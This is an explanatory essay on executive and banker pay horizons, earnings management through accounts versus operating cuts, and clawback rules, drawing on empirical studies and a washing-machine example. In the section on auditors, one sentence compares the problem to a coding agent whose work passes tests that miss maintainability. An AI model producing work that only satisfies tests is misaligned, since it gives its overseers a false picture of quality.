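The estimates depend on few close votes. Of the 808 proposals, 65 finished within five percentage points of the threshold and 19 within two and a half. The main estimate uses all 808 by fitting curves to the results on each side of the threshold. The gain in return on assets is barely statistically significant at the usual level. The companies all had activist shareholders, so the results may not apply to companies without them.

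It is also somewhat unclear what the votes changed. They were not binding, and Flammer and Bansal could not see which boards carried them out, although long-term CEO pay rose substantially after proposals passed. Managers may also have learned from a narrow win that shareholders were watching, which could affect investment without any change in pay. And the proposals covered more than slower vesting, since some asked for long-term incentive plans, which pay part of the award only if executives meet goals set several years ahead. Such plans lengthen the observation window as well as the deferral, so we can't tell how much slower vesting would have achieved by itself.

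### Acquisitions under long and short horizons

In acquisitions, it seems to matter whether CEOs must meet a goal to receive their shares or only wait. Li and Peng (2020), in *The Dark Side of Executive Compensation Duration*, found that CEOs with long pay duration made worse deals than CEOs with short pay duration. Investors reacted more negatively when the deals were announced, and the companies' later profits and share returns were significantly worse. This result came from plans under which shares vest with time, not from plans with performance conditions. Ladika and Sautner's draft also cites work by Xu on CEO employment contracts, according to which shorter horizons could lead to better acquisitions.

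Time-vesting shares do lose value after a bad deal, so it is puzzling that CEOs who hold them longer tend to make worse deals. Perhaps a CEO whose shares vest with time mainly needs to keep the job, and an acquisition may help with that. Or the boards that grant such pay may also be lax about acquisitions. Li and Peng's finding is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of what long vesting causes than the accounting deadline or the narrow votes. It is still a reason to doubt that a longer wait is enough without a better measure of performance.

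*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) found a problem at the end of the vesting period. Between 2006 and 2015, companies were slightly more likely to announce an acquisition or buy back their own shares in months when more of the CEO's equity vested. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a buyback that month was 1.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 24.5%, and the chance of announcing an acquisition was 0.2 points higher, compared with an average of 5.7%.

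Share returns after these events give some idea of the harm. The same increase in vesting equity was associated with returns that were 0.44% lower in each of the first two years after a buyback and 0.19% lower in the third. After acquisitions, returns were about 0.25% lower in each of the first two years, and the shortfall lasted four years when measured against similar companies. Acquisitions made when more equity was vesting also led to more goodwill write-downs, in which a company admits that a business it bought is worth less than it paid. CEOs often sold their own shares soon after announcing a buyback, which makes it hard to believe they thought the shares were cheap.

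In June 2012 the software company Bazaarvoice bought its main competitor, PowerReviews. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The US Department of Justice sued in January 2013 on competition grounds and eventually forced Bazaarvoice to sell PowerReviews, and the share price fell below $7. The harm began to surface only about seven months after the acquisition, and everyone could trace it to the deal, but those who had sold by then had already been paid at the higher price.

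The two findings on acquisitions are compatible. Pay duration is an average, and a CEO with a long average wait still has particular months when a lot of equity vests. A board could lengthen the average without reducing the temptation in those months.

### Directors' pay and operating cuts

Kuang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Director Compensation Duration and Corporate Short-Termism*, found less real earnings management at companies whose board directors' pay took longer to vest. We would expect the opposite if longer horizons only moved gaming into less visible forms. They calculated directors' pay duration just before 1,733 changes of CEO between 2006 and 2020, and followed each company for three years. Their measure of real earnings management combined unusually low spending on items such as research and advertising with unusually high production costs.

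Companies whose directors had longer pay duration did less real earnings management under the new CEO, but the effect was small. Pay duration that was one standard deviation longer was associated with a reduction in real earnings management of 3.3% of a standard deviation. The reduction was 9.0% among companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' forecasts, where gaming is more likely.

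Directors do not run the company, so the effect of their pay has to come through the CEO. Kuang and colleagues found that directors with longer pay duration gave the new CEO longer-duration pay and tended to appoint CEOs who scored higher on an index of long-term orientation. The index is crude, based on facts such as gender, an MBA degree and the size of a person's professional network. The link between directors' pay duration and operating cuts disappeared in companies where long-term institutional investors held large stakes, which suggests that directors' pay matters most where nobody else is monitoring the company closely.

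A court ruling provides a partial test of whether longer vesting for directors reduces real earnings management. *Seinfeld v. Slager* (2012) made it easier for shareholders to challenge the fairness of directors' pay. Companies incorporated in Delaware, which the ruling mainly affected, then lengthened their directors' vesting periods more than other companies did. Their real earnings management after a change of CEO also fell relative to other companies. But the threat of a lawsuit could have made directors more careful in general, so longer vesting may not explain the whole difference.

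Together with the accruals evidence, this suggests that longer vesting can reduce both accounting maneuvers and operating cuts. In the two-tactic model, by contrast, a longer window moved the agent from one tactic to the other. One likely reason for the difference is that delayed vesting reduces what an executive gains from any temporary rise in the share price, whichever tactic produced it, whereas a penalty for a traced accounting error discourages only accounting maneuvers.

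### Harms that surface after the data end

This evidence is weakest on later harms. Kuang and colleagues followed companies for three years, and Flammer and Bansal followed profits only to the fourth year after a vote. If harm surfaces at 10% a year, as tactic B's does, only a third of it appears within four years. In both studies, an executive who switched to slower-acting gaming would seem to have stopped gaming.

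Share prices can in principle reveal harm sooner because investors try to anticipate it, so the jump in price on the day of a narrow vote is useful evidence. But Edmans and colleagues found poor returns for years after buybacks and acquisitions, which suggests that investors were slow to notice what vesting had encouraged. A rise on the day of the vote therefore reflects investors' expectations, which could be wrong.

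The studies also measure only some kinds of conduct. The vesting study tracked research and capital spending, so a CEO who protected both but neglected maintenance or staff training would count as an improvement. Testing the total harm would require adding up all the forms of gaming before and after a company lengthened its vesting periods, and nobody has done this.

### Deferred bonuses at British banks

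The studies of executives help least with banks, the industry where regulators have gone furthest in imposing long horizons. Kuang and colleagues excluded financial companies. Gopalan and colleagues found that securities firms ranked 11th of 48 industries for CEO pay duration. That fits poorly with blaming short-term pay for the 2008 financial crisis, but they had only ten annual observations of CEOs in that industry.

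Before the 2025 reform, some senior managers at British banks had to wait until year three for the first portion of a deferred bonus and until year seven for the last. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, they could then face a retention period of six to twelve months, which is why some news reports gave the old maximum as eight years. In its 2024 consultation, the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed a minimum of five years for these managers and four for other staff whose work exposes the bank to material risk. The final rules went further, setting a four-year minimum for both groups, with vesting from the first year.

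The change in the schedule is larger than the cut from seven years to four suggests. If an old award vested in equal portions from year three to year seven, the average wait was five years. Under the new minimum, with equal portions in years one to four, it is two and a half. A manager with £468,000 of deferred bonus would still have had £374,400 unvested at the end of year three under the old schedule, compared with £117,000 under the new one.

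The regulator estimates that most adverse outcomes take more than three years to come to light. By then, the manager may already have received three-quarters of the deferred money, and the bank would have to claw that part back.

The regulators made the change largely for reasons of cost and competition. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists their aims as simpler and more proportionate rules, help for banks in attracting and keeping staff, and growth in the British economy. Sam Woods, the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, said in FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years* that the new rules would cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay that contributed to the 2008 crisis. The regulators also encouraged banks to link bonuses more closely to failures of risk management, which could improve the measure of performance despite the shorter wait.

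It remains uncertain whether seven-year deferral made British bankers behave better. The regulator's figures on when bad outcomes surface help in choosing a deferral period, but they do not show that deferral prevented any of them. Comparisons over time are difficult because capital requirements and supervision also became stricter after the crisis. Theory also does not imply that a shorter deferral must make bankers less careful, since Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a long enough mandatory delay leads shareholders to pay for less care.

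The reform may eventually provide better evidence. According to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked*, banks may choose to apply some of the new terms to unvested awards from earlier years. Some bankers could therefore receive old bonuses sooner than they expected, as American CEOs did when their companies sped up option vesting in 2005. But each bank will decide for itself, and researchers will have no accidental deadline to help them separate the effect of shorter deferral from the bank's reasons for choosing it.

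## Real earnings management: raising profit by changing the business

A company can raise this year's profit by the same amount by changing its accounts (accruals management) or its business (real earnings management), but the costs come at different times.

A washing machine maker might expect a profit of $50 million against a target of $60 million. It sells the machines under warranty, so it must count the expected cost of repairs as an expense in the year of the sale. An honest estimate is $40 million. If the finance chief lowers it to $30 million, profit reaches the target, although the company has no more cash and the machines break down as often as before. Next year the repairs cost $40 million, and the $10 million left out of the estimate reduces that year's profit.

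The finance chief could instead cancel a research project that would have cost $10 million this year. Profit again reaches $60 million. The project would have led to a quieter machine that went on sale in year four and added $6 million a year to profit for five years. The table shows profit in millions of dollars, ignoring tax and interest.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Each of years 4 to 8 | Total |
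|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 50 | 50 | 50 | 56 | 430 |
| Lower warranty estimate | 60 | 40 | 50 | 56 | 430 |
| Canceled research | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 410 |

The warranty change moves $10 million from one year to another without changing the total. The company loses $20 million overall by cutting research, but its profit never falls below $50 million, so no single year looks bad. An observer could see the loss only if they knew that profit could have been $56 million.

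A bonus based on two years' total profit would remove the gain from the warranty change. The bonus would have to cover five years to remove the gain from the research cut, because the cut still leaves total profit $4 million higher after year four.

The finance chief can postpone the warranty reversal by lowering the next estimate too, but the adjustments have to grow. To reach $60 million again, the company would have to lower its estimate by $20 million in year two and $30 million in year three, when it would be setting aside $10 million for repairs that cost $40 million. Finance chiefs interviewed by Graham and colleagues said that growing companies hope later profits will offset such reversals. If the business keeps getting worse, small adjustments can build up into large write-offs.

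### Spending cuts, overproduction and discounts

Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (2006) examines three operating tactics. The simplest is to cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising, staff training and maintenance. This raises profit and cash immediately, but later the company lacks new products, loses customers or has equipment break down.

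Overproduction is less obvious. Suppose the factory has fixed costs of $30 million a year, each machine costs another $100 to make, and the company will sell 300,000 machines. If it makes exactly that many, each carries $100 of fixed cost, and the goods sold cost $60 million. If it makes 400,000, each carries only $75 of fixed cost, so the 300,000 it sells cost $52.5 million and profit rises by $7.5 million. The company has spent an extra $10 million in cash on unsold machines. If it makes only 200,000 the next year to clear the stock, the cost of goods sold rises to $67.5 million, and the $7.5 million gain reverses. The company has also paid to store the extra machines.

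Discounts and easy credit move sales to an earlier period. Suppose a machine in stock cost $200 to make and normally sells for $300. A $50 discount in December persuades 100,000 people to buy then instead of in January. The company gains $5 million of profit this year and loses the $10 million it would have made next year. Customers may also learn to wait for the next discount, which lowers margins on later sales. Discounts and easy credit both bring in less cash per sale than usual, and easy credit also delays some of it.

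Some of these tactics show up sooner than others. Unsold machines appear in the inventory figures, and discounts that raise December sales are followed by a weak January. A two-year observation window would catch most of the cost of these two tactics but little of the cost of canceled research. A board that lengthened its window to two years could therefore push executives from discounts toward research cuts, even if it had already stopped all accounting maneuvers.

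### Why auditors rarely object

An auditor can check a warranty estimate against past claims and, a year later, against actual repairs. But when a company cancels a research project, its accounts correctly report lower research spending. The auditor checks that figure and doesn't judge whether the project was worth funding. Similarly, a coding agent's work can pass tests that don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

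One finance chief told Graham and colleagues that auditors can second-guess accounting policies but cannot easily challenge operating decisions made in the ordinary course of business. Another feared that a regulator would later treat even a proper accounting choice as manipulation. Roychowdhury notes that Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney's study of American enforcement actions over inflated profits lists none prompted by decisions about pricing, production or discretionary spending.

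The survey answers fit this difference in risk. Among changes to the business, 80% of executives said their company might cut discretionary spending, 55% said it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value, and 39% said it might offer customers incentives to buy sooner. The most popular accounting choice, at 40%, was to book revenue this quarter when the rules allowed either quarter. Fewer said their company might draw on reserves set aside earlier (28%) or postpone an accounting charge (21%), and only 8% said it might alter accounting assumptions such as the warranty estimate.

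Another question in the survey comes closer to isolating the effect of the target, because it asked about the same project with and without a missed forecast. The project would return 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, so it was worth taking. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss by ten cents a share.

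The survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which may have made accounting maneuvers less attractive or just harder to admit to. Only about a tenth of the invited executives replied. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2012) later surveyed 169 finance chiefs for *Earnings Quality* and reported that about 20% of companies manage earnings. This is compatible with the earlier survey's 80%, because many more companies might cut spending in a tight quarter than are managing earnings at any one time.

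The executives' stated motives suggest that much of the pressure to meet targets would remain if bonus periods were longer. Only 40% agreed that their company tried to meet targets to help employees earn bonuses, while 82% cited the share price and 77% the management team's reputation. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Executives may prefer not to name their bonus as a motive, but several pointed out that bonuses usually depend on internal targets higher than analysts' forecasts.

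### Operations first, accounts second

Managers have to change operations before the year ends, but they can adjust estimates afterward, while preparing the accounts. *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management* (Zang, 2012) found that managers use the estimates to correct for operational changes that turned out too large or too small. Suppose the washing-machine company expects in October to fall $10 million short and cuts $8 million from advertising and maintenance. It can then leave the warranty estimate almost or entirely unchanged if sales are better than expected, and adjust it more if they are worse. Roychowdhury argues against relying on estimates alone because the final gap may be too large for them to close, and by then it is too late to change operations.

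According to HKUST (2013), a summary from Zang's university, the study covered 6,680 annual observations from 1987 to 2008 of companies that had just met or beaten a profit benchmark. These companies tended to favor operating changes when accounting maneuvers were harder, which was the case when regulatory scrutiny was closer, when earlier maneuvers had used up some of the room for new ones, and when operating cycles were short. The second condition matches the warranty example, where each year's adjustment left less room for the next.

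Companies tended to raise profit through accounting rather than operating changes when operating changes would cost them more. These companies had weak competitive positions, poor finances, more scrutiny from institutional investors or higher tax rates. A company already losing customers can't easily afford to cut advertising, and institutional investors are probably better than others at recognizing a harmful cut.

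Zang concludes that tighter limits on accounting discretion lead managers to prefer a different method of managing earnings, which can cost investors more. *Real Activities Manipulation and Firm Valuation* cites work by Cohen, Dey and Lys that found that accruals management fell and real earnings management rose after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, model the same problem as a trade-off between informative accounts and efficient long-term investment. A clawback triggered only by corrected accounts could similarly shift managers toward real earnings management.

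Li (2017), in *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?*, disagrees with Zang and finds that the two methods complement each other. Both findings could be right. Suppose one company needs $4 million and gets half from each method, while another needs $10 million and also gets half from each. The second company uses more of both methods. But if auditors limit it to $1 million of accounting adjustments, it has to find the other $9 million in its operations. To learn whether a reform causes substitution, we need to see what companies do when one method becomes harder, because the two methods can be positively correlated even if companies substitute one for the other.

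### Estimating what a company would normally spend

Nobody can observe what a company would have spent if it had no target to meet, so Roychowdhury estimates it from other companies in the same industry and year. The first regression predicts discretionary spending D from the previous year's sales S, with both divided by the company's assets A at the start of the year:

$$\frac{D_t}{A_{t-1}}=a_0+a_1\frac{1}{A_{t-1}}+b\,\frac{S_{t-1}}{A_{t-1}}+\varepsilon_t$$

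The residual ε is the difference between what the company spent and what the regression predicts. With Roychowdhury's average coefficients, the regression predicts that a company with assets of $1,000 million and sales of $1,200 million last year would spend about $347 million. If it spends $300 million, its residual is −$47 million, or −4.7% of assets. The formula uses last year's sales because discounts may have inflated this year's, and inflated sales would make ordinary spending look low.

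The second regression predicts production costs, defined as the cost of goods sold plus the change in inventory. Here M stands for production costs and Δ for the change from the year before:

$$\frac{M_t}{A_{t-1}}=a_0+a_1\frac{1}{A_{t-1}}+b_1\frac{S_t}{A_{t-1}}+b_2\frac{\Delta S_t}{A_{t-1}}+b_3\frac{\Delta S_{t-1}}{A_{t-1}}+\varepsilon_t$$

Counting inventory makes overproduction visible. When the washing-machine company made 100,000 extra machines, its cost of goods sold fell from $60 million to $52.5 million, but its production costs rose from $60 million to $70 million. Discounts also raise production costs relative to sales, because each machine brings in less money.

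The third regression predicts operating cash flow from sales and the change in sales. Its residual is harder to interpret because overproduction and discounts lower cash flow, while spending cuts raise it.

Roychowdhury applied these measures to 21,758 annual observations of companies from 1987 to 2001, excluding banks and regulated industries. In 503 of them, the company reported a profit between zero and 0.5% of assets, so it narrowly avoided a loss. After adjusting for size, market valuation and profit, these companies' discretionary spending was lower than other companies' by 5.9% of assets, their production costs were higher by 5.0% of assets, and their cash flow was lower by 2.0% of assets.

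Research spending alone was only 0.8% of assets lower, and the evidence for that gap was weaker. Discretionary spending in this study includes all selling and administrative costs, so the 5.9% figure is a poor measure of canceled research.

### When a low residual is good management

A residual shows that a company differs from others in its industry, but not why. A manufacturer that sells cheap washing machines through large retailers may need little advertising and earn thin margins. Every year it would have low discretionary spending and high production costs relative to sales, the two signs Roychowdhury reads as manipulation. On average, the regression explains only 38% of the variation in discretionary spending, so the residuals reflect many differences in strategy and circumstances as well as any gaming.

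Roychowdhury compares companies in 30 narrow bands of profit and loss around zero. The band just above zero had the highest unexplained production costs and the lowest unexplained cash flow. If struggling companies were simply responding sensibly to hard times, companies with losses should show the same signs at least as strongly. The pattern is hard to explain unless some companies were trying to avoid a loss.

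Among companies reporting profits just above zero, the signs of real earnings management were also weaker where institutional investors owned more of the shares. Roychowdhury argues that sophisticated investors would have no reason to restrain these decisions if they were sensible. This pattern is weaker evidence, because institutions may prefer to invest in companies that manage their earnings less.

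The size of the effect is more doubtful than its existence. If the full spending gap of 5.9% of assets came from deliberate cuts, a typical company in the group would otherwise have reported a loss of more than 5% of its assets, which is a very large shortfall to make up in a year. When Roychowdhury compared the group only with companies whose profit or loss was within 7.5% of assets, the spending gap shrank to 1.8% and the production gap to 2.8%, which seem more believable.

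Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, describe a broader criticism by Ball, who considers many published estimates implausibly large. Ball also doubts that academics could detect distortions that auditors, with far better information, miss. The second point is weaker for real earnings management, because an auditor who notices a cut in research spending usually has no grounds to object.

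Gerakos and colleagues look at how profit reverses instead of using residuals. A lowered estimate should reduce the accruals part of later profit, while a spending cut should reduce the cash part through lost sales. They found evidence of both methods at companies whose annual profit rose slightly without any growth in sales. At companies that had just met or beaten analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts, they found evidence only of accruals management. They suggest that managers have little time to change operations in the last weeks of a quarter. This partly conflicts with the survey, in which most executives said their company might cut spending near the end of a quarter, though such cuts may be too small for the method to detect.

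The method also assumes that any lost sales show up in the year after the cut. If the washing-machine company cancels research that would have paid off from year four, its sales in year two don't change, so the test doesn't detect the loss.

Residuals are therefore better evidence about groups of companies than about any single company. A board that took back pay whenever spending fell below the prediction would also punish executives for canceling bad projects.

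### Performance after the target is met

If most of these cuts were sound, companies that made them should later do at least as well as those that did not. *Making Sense of Cents* (Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues, 2009) compared two groups of companies. The first just beat analysts' forecasts but had low-quality earnings, helped by spending cuts or accruals. The second just missed but had high-quality earnings. The first group's shares did better in the short term, but the advantage reversed over three years.

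Companies that cut discretionary spending to beat the forecast also issued more shares over the following year, and their insiders sold more. This suggests managers knew the share price was temporarily high.

Gunny (2010), in *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance*, reached a more favorable result. Companies that appeared to use operating changes to just meet a benchmark later performed better than companies that did not use them and either missed or just met it. One explanation is that meeting the benchmark helped the company. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 86% of executives agreed that it builds credibility with investors, and more credibility may get a company better terms from lenders and suppliers. Another explanation is that managers make these changes mainly when they expect better years ahead, so the later performance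 would have been good anyway.

The two studies also measure different things. Bhojraj and colleagues followed share prices, which can fall because investors had been too optimistic, even if the business is doing no worse. Gunny followed operating performance, which can improve even if the cuts did some harm. Neither comparison shows how the same company would have performed if it had kept spending and missed its target. A short follow-up can also miss slow harms. Over the first three years, the washing-machine company earns $160 million with the research cut and $150 million without it, so the cut would look like a success in a three-year study.

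## Clawbacks and the shift from accounting to operating cuts

A clawback lets a company recover a bonus after more of the consequences are known, but how much this helps with harms that surface slowly depends on what triggers it. American rules tie recovery to errors in the accounts, so they may apply to a finance chief who lowers the estimate of warranty costs, but not to one who cancels a research project.

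### What triggers recovery

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, could recover bonuses from a company's chief executive and finance chief if misconduct had led to false accounts. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, note that the SEC rarely used this power, probably because it had limited resources and misconduct is hard to prove. Congress dropped the misconduct test in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC implemented the change through Rule 10D-1, adopted in October 2022. Listed companies had to have recovery policies by late 2023.

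Under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), a company must recover pay when it has to restate its accounts (correct figures it has already published), whether or not anyone was at fault. The rule covers errors that were material to the old accounts, and smaller errors that would make the current year's accounts materially wrong if the company corrected them there or left them uncorrected. Boards can forgo recovery only in a few cases, such as when enforcing it would cost more than the amount to be recovered, and they may not compensate the executive for the loss.

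Suppose the finance chief of the washing machine company earns a bonus of 2% of profit. Lowering the warranty estimate raises profit from $50 million to $60 million and the bonus from $1 million to $1.2 million. If the company later restates profit to $50 million, the finance chief owes it $200,000. But the company has to restate only if the estimate was an error, for instance because it ignored repair records the company already had. If the $30 million estimate was reasonable but proved too low, the company records the extra cost in a later year and the finance chief keeps the extra $200,000.

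Recovery covers the three completed fiscal years before the date on which the company concluded, or should have concluded, that it had to restate. If the company uses calendar years, a bonus for 2024 can therefore be recovered only if that date falls before January 2028. The rule covers only pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure such as profit or the share price, so it excludes shares that vest purely with time.

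Repayment is a weak deterrent by itself. In the two-tactic model the penalty was larger than the gain, but here the finance chief only gives back the gain. If there is a 30% chance of a restatement in time to trigger repayment, the warranty change is still worth $140,000 on average, ignoring tax. Canceling the research project raises the bonus by the same $200,000 with no risk of repayment. The rule could therefore move the finance chief from one tactic to the other without making either unprofitable. A finance chief also risks dismissal, lawsuits and a damaged reputation after a restatement, but those risks existed before the rule.

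### How often companies have recovered pay

Companies must mark on the cover of their annual report whether the report corrects an earlier error, and whether the correction required them to check executives' pay. The table combines full-year counts from the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) with half-year counts from Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026). Both draw on the work of the analyst Olga Usvyatsky.

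| Period | Companies correcting an error | Companies checking pay | Companies recovering pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 289 | 53 | 2 |
| 2025 | 235 | 90 | 8 |
| First half of 2025 | 169 | 70 | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 |

The sums recovered have been small. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) describes a survey by the consultant Mark Borges, who found that 19 of the 118 companies that reported the result of a check had to recover pay. By August 2026 they had recovered $9.8 million in total, with a median of $193,000. One company waived repayment because it could not contact its former executives.

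Most restatements lead to no recovery because they leave the bonus unchanged. Usvyatsky read about 30 of the explanations companies gave in 2024. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025) reports that about 53% said the error had not affected the measures used to set pay.

The falling number of corrections is weak evidence that the rule deters errors. The 2024 figure was unusually high, partly because the SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers that May and new auditors then found errors in its former clients' accounts. Executives who know that a restatement will cost them money also have a reason to resist making one, which would lower the count without improving the accounts.

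The counts may become harder to compare, because in November 2026 the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed changing what companies disclose about pay, including clawbacks. The existing requirements remain in force for now, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

### What changed at the early adopters

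The best evidence on how executives respond comes from companies that adopted clawbacks before they had to. Among industrial companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American listed companies, the number with a clawback rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. Chan and colleagues asked whether executives at these companies switched from accruals management to real earnings management.

Companies that adopted clawbacks were larger, more indebted and slower-growing than other companies, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Chan and colleagues therefore estimated each company's likelihood of adopting a clawback from its size, growth, debt, board, past restatements and other traits. They paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose estimated likelihood was closest, then repeated the procedure on the pairs to improve the match. This left 236 pairs, with 3,556 annual observations from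 2000 to 2009.

They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at adopters with the change at their partners over the same years:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{adopters after}-\text{adopters before})-(\text{partners after}-\text{partners before})$$

At firms that adopted clawbacks, discretionary spending fell from 2.8% of assets above the level predicted by Roychowdhury's regressions to 0.9% below it, a drop of 3.7 points. At their partners it fell by 0.7 points. The difference is 3.0 points, or 2.4 in a regression that controls for changes in size, profitability and other conditions. The table gives the regression results. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if clawbacks made no difference.

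| Measure | Effect of adoption, % of assets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals, in years when they raised profit | −2.0 | 0.019 |
| Accruals, in all years | −0.2 | 0.757 |
| Discretionary spending | −2.4 | 0.023 |
| Operating cash flow | −1.4 | 0.025 |
| Production costs | +0.1 | 0.841 |
| Total earnings management | +2.6 | 0.064 |

At a company with assets of $1 billion, these effects amount to $20 million less in profit-raising accruals and $24 million less in discretionary spending. There was no sign of overproduction. Of the adopters, 58% moved from accruals management to real earnings management, compared with 30% of their partners, so many companies made the same move without a clawback.

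The evidence that total earnings management rose is weak. The p-value of 0.064 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rises to 0.117 when Chan and colleagues allow for differences in how the CEO is paid. The total also uses accruals in all years, and these accruals hardly changed, so the increase comes almost entirely from the operating side. The safer conclusion is that the total did not visibly fall.

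The total could stay the same while harm increased, because it counts a dollar of accounting adjustment the same as a dollar of operating cuts. In the washing machine example, only the research cut cost the company money in the long run.

The fall in cash flow is harder to interpret. Cutting research or advertising leaves a company with more cash, so spending cuts cannot explain it. Chan and colleagues attribute the fall to discounts and easy credit, which a company might offer to pull sales forward. But cash flow could also have fallen because customers had become slower to pay.

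### Where the shift was concentrated

The shift appeared mainly at high-growth companies, which were under the most pressure to meet targets. Chan and colleagues split the sample at the median ratio of market value to book value, a common measure of expected growth. At high-growth adopters, profit-raising accruals fell by 2.7% of assets, and a measure combining low spending with low cash flow rose by 3.9%. At low-growth adopters, the changes were 0.6% and 1.3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

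The pattern was similar for adopters with many transient institutional shareholders, which are funds that trade shares frequently. The combined operating measure rose by 4.7% of assets at these companies and by a statistically insignificant 1.2% at the rest. Adopting a clawback may therefore be less risky for a company with patient shareholders.

Adopters that increased their real earnings management became more profitable for a while. Their return on assets rose by 1.9 percentage points in the year of adoption, relative to their industry and the other companies in the sample. It was down by 2.2 points after two years and 1.8 points after three, which roughly canceled the gain. Their shares also did better in the first year and worse by the third, although the later result is borderline.

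Chan and colleagues conclude that these companies gave up long-term value for short-term profit, but the profit figures alone do not establish this. A company that spends unusually little in one year will report a high profit, and its profit will fall back when spending returns to normal, even if the cut did no harm. Three years of data would also not show any slower losses.

### What matching cannot rule out

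Matching makes adopters and their partners alike only in the traits that the researchers measured. A board worried about weak discipline might adopt a clawback and order cost cuts together. Spending would then fall after adoption without the clawback causing it, and the cuts might be sensible. A new chief executive could also introduce both. The researchers matched companies on data from 2006, so they could miss changes between then and an adoption in 2009.

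They did test how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the gap between 58% and 30%. The Rosenbaum bound was 4.64, which means an unmeasured trait would have to make one company's odds of adopting a clawback more than four and a half times those of its matched partner before it could account for the gap. A mild difference in corporate culture is therefore an unlikely explanation. An event that leads directly to both a clawback and cost cuts might still explain the gap, since it could easily change the odds by more than that.

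The results may also not carry over to Rule 10D-1, because boards adopted the early clawbacks voluntarily, wrote their own terms and could often decide whether to use them. The matched adopters were smaller on average than adopters as a whole. Now that nearly all listed companies must have a policy, researchers have few companies without one for comparison.

### The same shift after Sarbanes-Oxley

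Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found a similar shift after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it is harder to trace to clawbacks. The law applied to American listed companies generally, so they could not compare similar companies with and without the change, as Chan and colleagues had. The law also followed the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which had made accounting maneuvers riskier even without it.

Chan and colleagues point out that the law's sections on internal controls also improved the quality of accruals, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from its clawback. The SEC rarely used that clawback, so I doubt it accounts for much of the shift.

 

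### From research to machines

A company can cut research without investing less. Companies generally count research as a cost in the year they do it, but spread the cost of equipment over its life. If the washing machine company moves $10 million from research to equipment that lasts ten years, this year's cost falls from $10 million to $1 million, and profit rises by $9 million.

*Clawback adoptions, managerial compensation incentives, capital investment mix and efficiency* (Biddle, Chan and Joo, 2023) looked for this move at companies that invest regularly in research, comparing 136 that adopted clawbacks between 2005 and 2012 with 107 similar companies that did not, over 1,257 annual observations. Where the CEO's pay depended heavily on performance, research spending fell after adoption and spending on physical capital rose. The total of the two did not change significantly, so a board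 that watched only total investment would have missed the change.

Investment also became less efficient by two measures. After companies adopted clawbacks, their investment responded less to growth opportunities, as reflected in market value, and their research was less strongly linked to later revenue. The shift was larger at companies that had been more prone to misreporting, which fits the idea that executives were replacing accounting methods they could no longer use. The effect disappeared when Biddle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if each company had adopted its clawback two or three years earlier, so a trend already under way is an unlikely explanation.

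Owning shares did not protect research, since CEOs with more shares and options also made this shift. In an earlier draft with the same title, Biddle, Chan and Joo (2020) expected these CEOs to shift less because they would care more about long-run value. The published version instead predicts that they will make the shift, to keep up investors' belief in the company's growth. The study measures how much a CEO gains when the share price rises, not how long the CEO must wait to sell, so this result does not contradict the evidence that longer vesting protects investment.

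Other studies report different effects on investment. Biddle and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2020) and Babenko and colleagues (2023), who both found no significant change in research spending after companies adopted clawbacks. Liu and colleagues also found lower capital spending. Some of this work suggests that clawbacks make executives more cautious or curb wasteful investment. The samples differ, and a shift among research-heavy manufacturers might not show up in an average across all companies. For now, the fall in research spending is less certain than the fall in profit-raising accruals.

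### Why a clawback might increase operating cuts

A two-period model helps to show when substitution should occur. Suppose a manager is $10 million short of this year's target and will leave after next year. An accounting adjustment reverses next year, while the manager is still there. The loss from an operating cut comes mostly after the manager has gone. Let a be the accounting adjustment and m the operating cut, in millions of dollars, and suppose that their personal costs to the manager are ca²/2 and dm²/2, so that each extra dollar is riskier than the one before. A manager who must close a gap of G at the lowest personal cost chooses

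$$a=\frac{d}{c+d}\,G,\qquad m=\frac{c}{c+d}\,G$$

If c and d are both 1, the manager uses $5 million of accounting adjustments and $5 million of operating cuts. If a clawback raises c to 3, the accounting adjustments fall to $2.5 million and the operating cuts rise to $7.5 million. If each dollar cut loses the company's owners a net $2, as in the canceled research project, their loss rises from $10 million to $15 million.

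This result depends on the manager having a target to meet. If the manager instead earns a share of profit and has no gap to close, the best size of the operating cut depends only on its own costs and benefits, so a clawback reduces the accounting adjustment without changing the operating cut. The shift is concentrated among high-growth companies, which supports the version with a target because investors punish those companies most when they miss one.

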